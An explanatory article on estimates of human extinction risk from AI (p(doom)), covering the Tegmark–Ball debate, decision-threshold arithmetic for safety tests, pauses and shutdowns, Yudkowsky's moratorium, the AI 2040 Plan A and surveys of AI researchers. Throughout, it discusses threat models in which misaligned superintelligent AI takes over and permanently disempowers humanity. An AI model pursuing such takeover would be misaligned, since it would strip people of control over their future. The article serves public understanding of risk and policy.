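# Perceived reasonableness and expert disagreement about the risk of human extinction from AI

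## What is being estimated, and what "reasonable" can mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers, executives and officials disagree widely about how likely this is. Well-known figures in the field have published estimates from below 0.01% to above 99.9%. The disagreement matters for policy because serious precautions are expensive, and whether they seem worth the expense depends largely on how likely one thinks the danger is. People who start from very different probabilities often call each other's plans, and sometimes each other, unreasonable.

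A debate held late in 2025, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, shows how this happens. The question was whether to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public supports it. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued for the ban. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued against it. The podcast host, Liron Shapira, asked each for a probability. Ball put the chance that AI systems take control of the world and kill large numbers of people at under 1%, perhaps 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if the United States continues without anything like a Food and Drug Administration for AI.

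Their views of each other's policies were consistent with these figures. Tegmark asked whether it could be reasonable for superintelligence to face fewer rules than sandwiches. Ball answered that a ban or a licensing regime would block many useful systems, give established interests a way to resist technological change and perhaps leave research to a state-approved monopoly, and that the evidence did not justify these harms. Shapira suggested that the two might be closer on policy than they sounded, and that they mainly disagreed about what would happen without new policy.

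That is probably right, but the two figures are estimates of different things. Ball first asked whether "doom" meant human extinction, and Tegmark asked whether a permanent *1984* would count. Ball's 0.01% excludes tyranny, Ball's own nightmare scenario, which Ball thought licensing would make more likely. Tegmark's 90% applies only to a world without regulation, and Tegmark was fairly optimistic that governments would step in.

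### The outcomes

Extinction means that no humans remain. Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, though people may still be alive. Most specialists count both as existential catastrophes. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted by a commenter under Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)*, 2024). Extinction destroys that potential, and so might a future in which people live comfortably but never again decide anything important.

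Much of the concern is about misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals that their developers and users did not intend. A misaligned chatbot is a nuisance or, at worst, a local danger, but a misaligned superintelligence might gain power that nobody could take back, which specialists call an AI takeover. People might also cause a catastrophe by using AI to fight a more destructive war or to make a dictatorship permanent. Only some estimates include these cases.

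The boundaries are uncertain too. If humans kept the solar system and AI systems took the rest of the universe, some people would call that disempowerment and others a good outcome. A person who expects AI to kill all but a few thousand people can honestly put the risk of extinction near zero.

Another comment under King's essay illustrates how this can cause misunderstanding. Alice and Bob both think disempowerment very likely, and neither is especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Alice says that her probability of doom is 90%. Bob takes "doom" to mean that everyone dies, says 5%, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks disempowerment unlikely, but he puts it at 95% and accepts it for the sake of progress. She has mistaken a disagreement about whether disempowerment would be tolerable for one about how likely it is.

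### "p(doom)" and the 2023 statement

The shorthand p(doom) stands for a person's subjective probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It comes from LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, whose members like to attach explicit probabilities to their beliefs. The earliest known use is a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler, a sceptic. He was writing about the end of the world in general, and suggested attention-seeking as one reason people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). The term remained insiders' slang until 2023, when it spread after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the danger. By the end of that year, newspapers were explaining it to general readers.

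On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence declaration. Its *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers of that scale. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, and it notes that no leader of Meta had signed.

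The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, which helps explain how so many people could agree to it. That July, Bengio spoke of a probability of about 20%. By December, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had given a figure above 80%.

Some of the people most worried about AI dislike the term p(doom), including Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic researchers. Others have assumed that Yudkowsky invented it. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Yudkowsky objects that a useful figure has to be conditional on what people do, that two people with the same figure may have very different models behind it, and that people use the number socially as a kind of astrological sign. King likewise calls it a shibboleth, a word that marks who belongs to the group.

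Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Several commenters found this no clearer. The question leaves open whose policy is at issue and how small the remaining risk must be before extinction counts as prevented. The post that reproduces the thread defends using numbers in moderation, arguing that a rough range is better than a word like "unlikely" because readers interpret such words differently. This defence seems sound, provided the speaker also states the question.

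### One person, several numbers

King lists several things p(doom) can mean, including the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after someone builds superintelligence. These probabilities can differ widely. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who think that current language models will never reach human-level generality, but that whatever does reach it will be hard to align. Such people may give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100 without contradicting themselves.

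Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave the fullest set of answers from one person in April 2023. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out much of the breakdown. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, of which 15 percentage points were for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 for takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, with 11 points for takeover and 9 for other causes such as war or terrorism. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years at 46%. If every takeover counts towards the 46%, about 15 points remain for futures that go permanently wrong with neither a takeover nor mass death.

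Any of these estimates could be reported as Christiano's p(doom). Noor Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* reported his podcast remark that there was a 10–20% chance of takeover with many or most humans dead. Public lists of p(doom) figures put him at 50%, close to his 46% estimate. Both reports are fair. When a reader asked about a world that makes no effort to avoid takeover, Christiano raised his 15% estimate to about 50%, though he doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent situation. He also warned that all his figures were rough, and that he might answer the same question with 33% one day and 66% another.

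The arithmetic that links such answers is simple. Suppose that a person gives a 40% chance of catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence by 2100, and a 50% chance that someone does. The first figure is a conditional probability, because it assumes that a certain event happens. To get the unconditional probability, one weights the risk in each case by the chance of that case:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if built) × P(built) + P(catastrophe if not built) × P(not built)

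If the risk from AI without superintelligence is zero, this gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%. The zero is a simplification, since weaker AI might also contribute to a catastrophe. A few more invented assumptions produce a whole family of answers from the same person:

| Question | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if someone builds superintelligence by 2100 without strict controls | assumption | 60% |
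| Catastrophe, if someone builds it by 2100 under strict controls | assumption | 20% |
| Catastrophe, if someone builds it by 2100 and strict controls are as likely as not | average of 60% and 20% | 40% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, all things considered | 40% × 50% chance of building it | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100, if half of the catastrophes kill everyone | 20% × 50% | 10% |
| Catastrophe by 2030, if the chance of superintelligence by then is 10% | 40% × 10% | 4% |

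A journalist could quote this person at 60% or at 4%, and readers would form quite different impressions of their views. People with different views can also give the same figure. Someone who is certain that superintelligence will arrive by 2100, and thinks it 20% likely to end in catastrophe, reaches the same 20% overall while disagreeing with the first person about both how likely superintelligence is to arrive and how dangerous it would be.

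The condition that causes the most trouble is how people respond to the danger. Someone may give a low figure because they are sure governments will notice the danger and slow down. Someone who hears only the figure may conclude that there is no need to slow down. The post on Yudkowsky's thread therefore recommends giving at least two figures: one for superintelligence built soon, with present techniques and under present conditions, and one for all things considered. A commenter objected that developers will not be using present techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the first figure may greatly overstate the risk, and people will still quote it as a forecast. The objection is a good reason to label the two figures carefully, but giving only one figure invites the same confusion.

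### Three senses of "reasonable"

When Tegmark asked Ball whether it was reasonable to have no safety standards, the word could have meant several things.

"Reasonable" can describe an estimate that fits the evidence. This depends on which arguments a person considered in reaching the figure, how they weighed them, and whether they are more confident than the evidence allows. Christiano made this kind of criticism in 2023 when he said he had little sympathy for people confident that the risk is real and hard to fix, or for people confident that it is not.

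"Reasonable" can also describe a plan that fits the person's estimate. This test accepts the estimate and asks whether the proposal makes sense given its downsides and what the person values. Both debaters do fairly well by this test. Opposing a ban is sensible for someone who puts the risk at 0.01% and strongly fears tyranny, and it would be strange not to demand regulation if you thought the risk was 90% without it.

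Finally, "reasonable" can describe a view that people can voice without losing standing. Political writers call the range of such views the Overton window. Whether a view falls within it depends on the audience and the date as well as on the view's merits.

A view can be reasonable in any one of these senses but not in the others. Suppose a man watches one film, becomes certain that AI will kill everyone by 2030, and quits his job to campaign for an international shutdown of AI development. His plan follows from his estimate, but the estimate has almost no support, and his colleagues think he is being irrational. Now suppose a researcher has studied the arguments for years and puts the risk at 30%, yet supports no precautions, even though she pays every year to insure her house against a much smaller chance of fire. Her estimate may be excellent, but supporting no precautions is inconsistent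 with it unless she thinks that every available one would fail or do more harm than good.

Standing does not always match either of these. An official who dismisses the subject without having read about it may lose no respect in a ministry where everyone else does the same. In some circles, the pressure is instead to give a high estimate. King complains that many people use a high p(doom) to signal membership of the group, which does not make the figure more accurate.

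People may also be reluctant to state a well-supported estimate publicly. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* argued that public summaries had understated what specialists believed. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at 1% to 10%. According to the commenter, more than 80% of specialists thought it was above 10%. The commenter relied on private correspondence, so this is weak evidence about the field, but it suggests that some researchers privately share estimates they would not publish.

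The 2023 statement was a deliberate attempt to change what people could say. Its preamble, more than twice as long as the statement itself according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), says that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement posted the same day, that they hoped to bring the subject "further into the overton window". The signatures contained no new argument about whether AI would kill anyone, but they gave outsiders some evidence by showing that people who knew the technology took the danger seriously. They mainly made it safer for researchers who already held that view to say so. By September 2026, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic could publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%.

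## How a risk estimate determines which plans look reasonable

A plan is reasonable given a person's risk estimate if it prevents more expected harm than it causes. Doctors face a similar choice when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease, because treatment helps a sick patient but exposes a healthy one to side effects with no benefit. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how likely a disease has to be before treatment is the better choice. When a test is available, there are two thresholds. Below the lower one the doctor should neither test nor treat, between the two the doctor should test, and above the upper one the doctor should treat without testing. Two doctors who agree completely about the drug can therefore make opposite decisions because one thinks the disease is more likely.

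### The decision threshold

The same reasoning applies to precautions against AI. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the precaution, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. Let r be the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and C its cost. Without the precaution the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is p × (1 − r) × L, so the precaution saves p × r × L. It is worth taking when

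p × r × L > C

The decision threshold, written p*, is the probability at which the two sides are equal:

p* = C / (r × L)

The threshold is low for a precaution that is cheap or effective, and it falls further as the possible loss grows.

Medical writers usually state the rule differently. *The threshold model revisited* compares the expected values of treating and not treating, which are equal when the probability of illness is H / (H + B). Here H is the harm of treating someone healthy, and B is the net benefit of treating someone ill. In the AI case, a needless precaution wastes C, so H = C. A needed one saves rL but still uses C, so B = rL − C. H + B is therefore rL, and the threshold is again C / (rL).

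This formula requires an estimate of the risk without the precaution, such as Tegmark's figure for a world without regulation, rather than an all-things-considered estimate.

### A worked example

Suppose a government can choose one of three precautions, or none. It can require safety tests, join a pause (a temporary halt to the development of more capable AI systems), or join a shutdown (an internationally enforced, open-ended ban on building superintelligence). The figures below are invented. The loss L is 1, so a cost of 0.05 means a twentieth of everything at stake.

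| Precaution | Cost (C) | Share of risk removed (r) | Better than nothing above | Best of the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.5% | from 0.5% to about 2.7% |
| Pause | 0.005 | 0.2 | 2.5% | from about 2.7% to 15% |
| Shutdown | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10% | above 15% |

The last two columns differ because a precaution can be better than doing nothing but worse than an alternative that sacrifices less. Moving from tests to a pause sacrifices an extra 0.0049 and removes an extra 0.18 of the risk, so it is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.0049 / 0.18, or about 2.7%. Moving from a pause to a shutdown sacrifices an extra 0.045 and removes an extra 0.3 of the risk, so it is worthwhile when the risk is above 15%.

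For a person who puts the risk at 0.1%, safety tests prevent an expected loss of 0.00002 but cause a loss of 0.0001, five times as much. A pause causes 25 times the loss it prevents, and a shutdown 100 times. She considers even the tests wasteful and thinks someone campaigning for a shutdown has lost all sense of proportion.

A person who puts the risk at 50% judges the same plans very differently. A pause would lower the risk to 40%, for a net benefit of 0.095, compared with 0.2 for a shutdown. Choosing the pause over the shutdown therefore gives up about a tenth of everything at stake. He considers the pause negligent and sees little point in arguing with the woman who objects to safety tests. At around 5%, the median answer of AI researchers in a large 2023 survey, the pause has the highest net benefit.

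These people disagree only about p. They accept the same costs and the same estimates of what each precaution would achieve, and none of them has reasoned badly.

People who agree about p can still disagree about the plan. Suppose two people both put the risk at 25%, but one puts the loss from a shutdown at 0.1 instead of 0.05. For that person, the extra loss from going beyond a pause is 0.095, and the threshold for preferring a shutdown rises from 15% to about 32%. That person therefore wants a pause, while the other wants a shutdown. Comparing only their probabilities would not show them why they disagree.

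### What else changes the verdict

Doubts about whether a plan would work raise the risk estimate needed to justify it, just as greater downsides would. If some AI development continued despite a shutdown, so that the shutdown removed 30% of the risk instead of 50%, it would be better than a pause only if the estimated risk of extinction were above 45%.

The most common reason for such doubts is that rivals may not stop. If one country paused alone and this removed only 2% of the risk, the pause would reduce the risk no more than safety tests do and cost fifty times as much, so no estimate of the risk, however high, would justify preferring it. If that country was also the most careful developer, pausing might give a less careful one the lead and increase the danger. In that case r, the share of the risk that the pause removes, would be negative, and a higher risk estimate would strengthen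 the argument against pausing alone.

Companies are in a similar position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that writes scenarios about advanced AI, asked an audience of about a hundred people how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. About 40% of the audience worked at leading AI companies. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the typical answer was a lead of about three months, of which the company would give up a third. A show of hands is weak evidence, but if the audience was right, a company would voluntarily delay its work by about one month for safety.

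A precaution can also create dangers, which should count as part of its expected loss. Ball's main objection to licensing, for example, was that it might lead to tyranny. If a shutdown created a 10% chance of a permanent dictatorship half as bad as extinction, this would add 0.05 to its expected loss, the same doubling as in the example above. But *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo et al., AI Futures Project, 2026) predicts that, even if companies align their AI systems, a race would leave a tiny group, or one person, in control of the world's only superintelligences. Someone who agrees should add that danger to the expected loss from doing nothing.

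Delaying AI would also delay the medicines and wealth that more capable systems might bring. This loss looks largest to someone who cares mostly about people alive today and expects AI to extend their lives. How large it is depends on what a pause would stop. In a column on Kokotajlo's proposals, Semafor's *View* (2026) argued that existing capabilities would be enough for years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped.

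Finally, L depends on whether future generations are counted. If including them makes extinction ten times as bad and the costs stay the same, every threshold in the table falls to a tenth of its value, and a shutdown becomes the best choice above 1.5%. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions, may multiply the loss by far more than ten. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that this reasoning implies people now alive should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which no democratic government could adopt as policy. They argue that the cost-benefit analysis governments already apply to other dangers is enough to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

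### Economic models of the acceptable risk

US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Spread over two decades, that might justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the scenarios in his model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

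With these values, a small reduction in risk is enough to justify a cheap precaution. A measure that costs $1,000 a person is worth taking if it lowers the risk of death by at least one in 10,000. If the original risk is 1%, the measure has to remove only a hundredth of it.

Whether to build the technology at all is a harder question. Jones considered it in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which assumes that AI brings both faster growth and a chance of extinction. The answer depends especially on how much utility (economists' measure of how good an outcome is for people) the already rich gain from becoming richer.

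A basic version of the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction, that society can stop whenever it likes and keep its gains, and that a year of life is at first worth six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI is worth the gamble as long as 1% of the value of life is less than 10% of consumption, which means until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people grow richer, so that point comes eventually. When it comes depends on the utility function:

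- If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility (a logarithmic function), society should run the gamble for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%.
- If every doubling adds only half as much utility as the one before, society should stop after about four and a half years. Consumption is up by 57%, and the accumulated chance of extinction is about 4%.

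Both groups agree on the growth rate and the danger. They differ only in their assumption about the value of great wealth, which moves the acceptable risk from 4% to 33%.

In the second case utility is also bounded, meaning that it approaches a ceiling as wealth grows. On these figures people start with six units of utility and can never have more than seven, so even limitless wealth could justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough fortune could justify almost any gamble. If AI extended lives by curing diseases, even people with bounded utility might accept a considerable risk, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra wealth does.

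Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion from a wider set of scenarios, including some in which a misaligned AI takes over and humanity dies out only later. Under what they consider realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to lower even a small extinction risk, and might prefer not to develop the technology unless the risk could be eliminated. In their results, only unbounded utility can reverse that preference, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

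These models simplify in ways that matter for policy. In each, a single planner decides for everyone. *modifying jones ai dilemma model*, an online walk-through of the 2024 paper, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". The basic version also assumes that the economy can grow only with AI. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary and extension of the paper written for effective altruists, allows for growth from other sources and for a pause in deployment to work on safety. Growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because the economy would still grow without AI.

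### Do 2% and 20% call for the same policy?

People who worry about AI sometimes argue that the exact risk estimate hardly matters. In online discussions of a shutdown in 2023, one participant found it strange that anyone could consider the difference between 10% and 90% decisive, since either would be an emergency. Another, who put the risk at about 5%, saw little practical difference between that and 50%.

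In the worked example, the risk estimate affects which policy is best. Someone who puts the risk at 2% should choose safety tests, while someone who puts it at 20% should choose a shutdown, which costs 500 times as much. But if including future generations makes the loss ten times as large, both should choose a shutdown. The difference between 2% and 20% doesn't affect whether the safety tests alone are worthwhile, with or without future generations, because both estimates are well above the 0.5% threshold. Two estimates call for the same policy when no threshold lies between them. People who say that the number hardly matters are usually assuming, often without saying so, that precautions cost little compared with what is at stake.

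A risk estimate alone does not determine whether a person should support government intervention or leaving developers alone. Someone who puts the risk at 60% may think that officials would make it worse. Someone who puts it at 3% may still support an international agreement because they think it would end a dangerous race with few drawbacks.

A very low risk estimate, though, can be enough to rule out a precaution. A precaution can at most remove all of the risk, so r is at most 1 and the threshold is at least C / L. If C / L is 0.05 for a shutdown, a person whose estimate is below 5% should reject it however well it would work. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a broadly favourable review of Kokotajlo's proposals. Mowshowitz writes that people who do not expect superintelligence any time soon should oppose such a plan and say so plainly.

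The risk estimate, p, and the effectiveness of a plan, r, are also less independent than they look in the formula. Someone who thinks aligning a superintelligence is extremely hard will have a high p as a result. They will also give safety research a low r, since research is unlikely to solve so hard a problem in time. They therefore have two reasons to prefer a shutdown to a plan that relies on research. This helps explain why p(doom) often predicts a person's favoured policy fairly well, even though it does not determine it.

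### Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal

In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an essay in *Time* magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Its premise was that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He proposed that governments track sales of specialised AI chips. He argued that member countries should be willing to destroy a prohibited cluster of these chips by air strike if a country outside the agreement built one, and that they should fear a violation of the moratorium more than a war between states. He accepted that this carried some risk of nuclear war.

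Some rough figures, again invented, illustrate how much the verdict depends on that premise. In this example, the moratorium removes 80% of the risk. It does harm equal to 0.05 of what is at stake, as before, and adds a 10% chance of a nuclear war that destroys 0.3 of what is at stake. The total expected harm is 0.08, so the threshold is 0.08 / 0.8, or 10%. For someone who puts the risk at 95%, the plan prevents an expected loss of 0.76, more than nine times the harm it does. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, it prevents an expected loss of 0.008, a tenth of the harm it does, and risks millions of lives to avert something they consider very unlikely. Critics who call the plan radical without giving an estimate are assuming a low one, as its defenders point out.

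Much of the argument that followed was about how drastic the proposal was. Supporters complained that people mistook it for a call for unilateral bombing, when the essay proposed a treaty with an enforcement clause, similar to how states treat nuclear and biological weapons. They noted that air strikes on enrichment plants have long been a real, if controversial, option against countries seeking nuclear weapons, even though the chance that one more nuclear power would cause human extinction is far below 10%. Opponents answered that states very rarely go to war over breaches of arms treaties, and that such an attack would be an almost unprecedented violation of sovereignty.

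One critic pointed out that history would continue after a nuclear war, which the simple calculation leaves out. The survivors would still have to deal with AI, would probably find it harder to cooperate, and might regard AI safety with disgust if it had caused the war. These effects increase the harm and lower the share of the risk removed. If the harm doubled to 0.16 and the share fell to 0.4, the threshold would be 40%.

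That is a serious objection for anyone who puts the risk of extinction near 10% or 20%, but someone who puts it at 95% can fully accept the objection and still support the plan. To change that person's mind, a critic would have to show that the estimate is too high or that the moratorium would achieve almost nothing.

### Plan A and a shutdown

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2040*, which recommends a strategy called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They account for the world's AI chips, inspect data centres and make all AI research public, so that dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. Each side can destroy the other's data centres if it cheats, an arrangement *AI 2040* calls mutually assured compute destruction. Developers keep building more capable systems, but slowly. Their systems reach the level of top human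 experts after about five years and superintelligence only in 2040, once there is very high confidence that it is aligned. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, a co-author, as wanting the transition to take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year.

The authors compare this with four alternatives. Plan B is to sabotage China's efforts, Plan C is for the leading developer to spend its lead on safety, and Plan D is to race. Plan S is a shutdown, which the authors are sympathetic to but do not recommend.

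Qubit reports that team members put the chance of literal human extinction from misaligned AI at between 10% and 30%. In the worked example, a shutdown is the better choice across most of that range, yet they prefer to keep building. Eli Lifland, another author, gave his main reason in an online exchange. He put the chance that an international deal would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years at roughly 35–40%, with a wide margin of error. If a shutdown collapsed after three years, the world would have gained little but time, whereas if Plan A collapsed then, researchers would have spent those years working with better AI systems on alignment and on ways to stabilise the deal.

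One more invented calculation makes the structure of this argument clearer. Suppose that a deal that holds removes 60% of the risk under Plan A and 80% under a shutdown, and that a deal that collapses still removes 30% under Plan A but only 10% under a shutdown. If h is the chance that the deal holds, then on average

- Plan A removes 0.6h + 0.3(1 − h) of the risk
- a shutdown removes 0.8h + 0.1(1 − h) of the risk

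The two are equal when h is one half, so the shutdown is better if the deal will probably hold, and Plan A is better if it probably will not. On Lifland's figures, a deal has a 60–65% chance of lasting five years, which would favour the shutdown. If deals kept failing at the same rate, the chance of lasting ten years would be only about 36–42%, which would favour Plan A. The risk estimate p multiplies both sides equally, so it does not affect the comparison. If the two plans cost the same, people who put the risk at 10% should make the same choice as people who put it at 90%.

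Supporters of a shutdown dispute the other inputs. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. But Soares doubts that it would work as written. He expects that people who use AI systems to help with alignment will probably converge on wrong answers and will continue when the honest conclusion would be to back off. He thinks the attempt might still be worthwhile, because it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown.

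Others argue that a shutdown would be easier to enforce. Inspectors can check a rule like "train nothing new", whereas Plan A needs officials to make fine judgements about safety for years, and dozens of companies to apply the best available techniques every time. Lifland concedes that a shutdown is simpler and harder to get wrong at the start. Some critics also measure success differently. One expects Plan A to be slightly better than a shutdown at preventing extinction, but thinks the worlds where it succeeded would still end in permanent disempowerment. Two people could agree on all of this and still choose different plans if one counts only deaths and the other counts loss of control.

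A failed deal would be a problem for Plan A too. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that continued AI progress under the plan would make a very fast race possible. A country that broke the agreement might have millions of AI systems as capable as human experts, and a few days' delay in detecting the breach or destroying its data centres could be fatal. The country might also smuggle out a model and its algorithms just before the data centres were destroyed, and be far ahead when everyone rebuilt. If this is right, a Plan A that collapsed might remove much less than 30% of the risk, or even add to it.

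Plan A and a shutdown may differ less than the argument over them suggests. Many supporters of a shutdown expect humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after long preparation, and the preferred version of Plan A would halt progress for three to five years and then resume it slowly. Both camps would replace the present race with an enforceable agreement between the great powers. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% would probably reject both plans, because they give up far too much to avoid so small a risk. Mowshowitz, who would have liked a slower timetable than Plan A's, wrote in *Being Against Handoverism* that every alternative to handing control to AI systems looked at least as doomed, except not building superintelligent AI.

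### A survey that asked for a threshold

Surveys usually ask people how large the risk is but not how much risk they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, asked national security practitioners both questions. Its staff invited 350 people through professional networks and personal recommendations, and 111 completed the questionnaire between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute supported the project. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) warn in their report, *AI and the Future of National Security*, that the sample is not representative and probably overrepresents people who already consider AI an important policy issue.

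Respondents estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and 26% put it at 10% or higher. According to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of the results, 40% put it at 5% or higher. A majority put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents how high a risk of catastrophe they would tolerate in exchange for the economic and strategic gains from leading the world in AI. The largest group, 35%, would accept only a risk below 1%. Another 26% set the limit at 5% or higher, including 12% who set it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name a figure.

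Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Among them, 45% put the risk in a higher range than the level they find acceptable, 16% put it in the same range, and 39% put it in a lower one. The headline result, that 61% put the risk at or above their acceptable level, combines the first two groups.

The 61% is 34 of 56 people, fewer than a third of everyone who took part. The 16% whose estimate and limit fell in the same range could be on either side of their limit, so fewer than half of the 56 are clearly above it. Even so, 25 experienced practitioners estimated a risk clearly higher than they thought society should accept, which is hard to dismiss as a fringe view.

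Respondents could give these answers without supporting a pause or a shutdown. In the formula's terms, they gave p and a general limit on p, but not the cost or effectiveness of any particular precaution. A former official could put the risk at 10%, consider anything above 1% intolerable, and still oppose a pause because they expect China to ignore it. The catastrophe in question was also much broader than extinction. It would include an engineered pandemic that killed 10 million people, which a government might try to prevent by screening orders for synthetic DNA, without restricting AI development.

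## What surveys of AI researchers found

Most published estimates of the risk come from people who chose to speak about it, who tend to hold strong views. Surveys are meant to capture the views of ordinary AI researchers, including the many who have never publicly discussed extinction. In the largest series of surveys, about half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or higher. When another team asked researchers for their greatest worry about AI, only about 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, but both depend heavily on how the question was worded and who replied.

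### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The best-known figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the first two rounds, her team invited researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. In 2022, when 738 people (17% of those invited) took part, the median was again 5%, but the median chance of an extremely good outcome had fallen from 20% to 10%.

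The 2023 round was much larger. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) emailed researchers who had published the year before at any of six major AI conferences and journals. They reached 18,459 working addresses in October 2023, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and participants received $50 or an equivalent donation to charity for about 15 minutes' work.

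The survey measured views on extinction in two ways. All participants divided 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", from extremely good to extremely bad. They had to assume that someone would eventually build such intelligence, defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Later, each participant received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The general version was about the probability that advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version covered only outcomes caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third limited the general question to the next 100 years.

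| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General wording | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Caused by inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" effect, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

News reports often give the last column as a range, 38% to 51%. Each figure in it belongs to a different question.

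ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the date by which researchers saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. There was no comparable rise in their estimates of the danger. On the general wording the mean was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and on the long-run question it fell from 14% to 9%.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

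For the general wording of the question, the mean answer is more than three times the median. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, so a minority of very high answers can raise it a lot.

Suppose that ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%, almost exactly as in the survey. The two highest answers make up nearly three quarters of the total. If the highest answer were 100% instead of 70%, the mean would rise to 19.4% and the median would stay at 5%.

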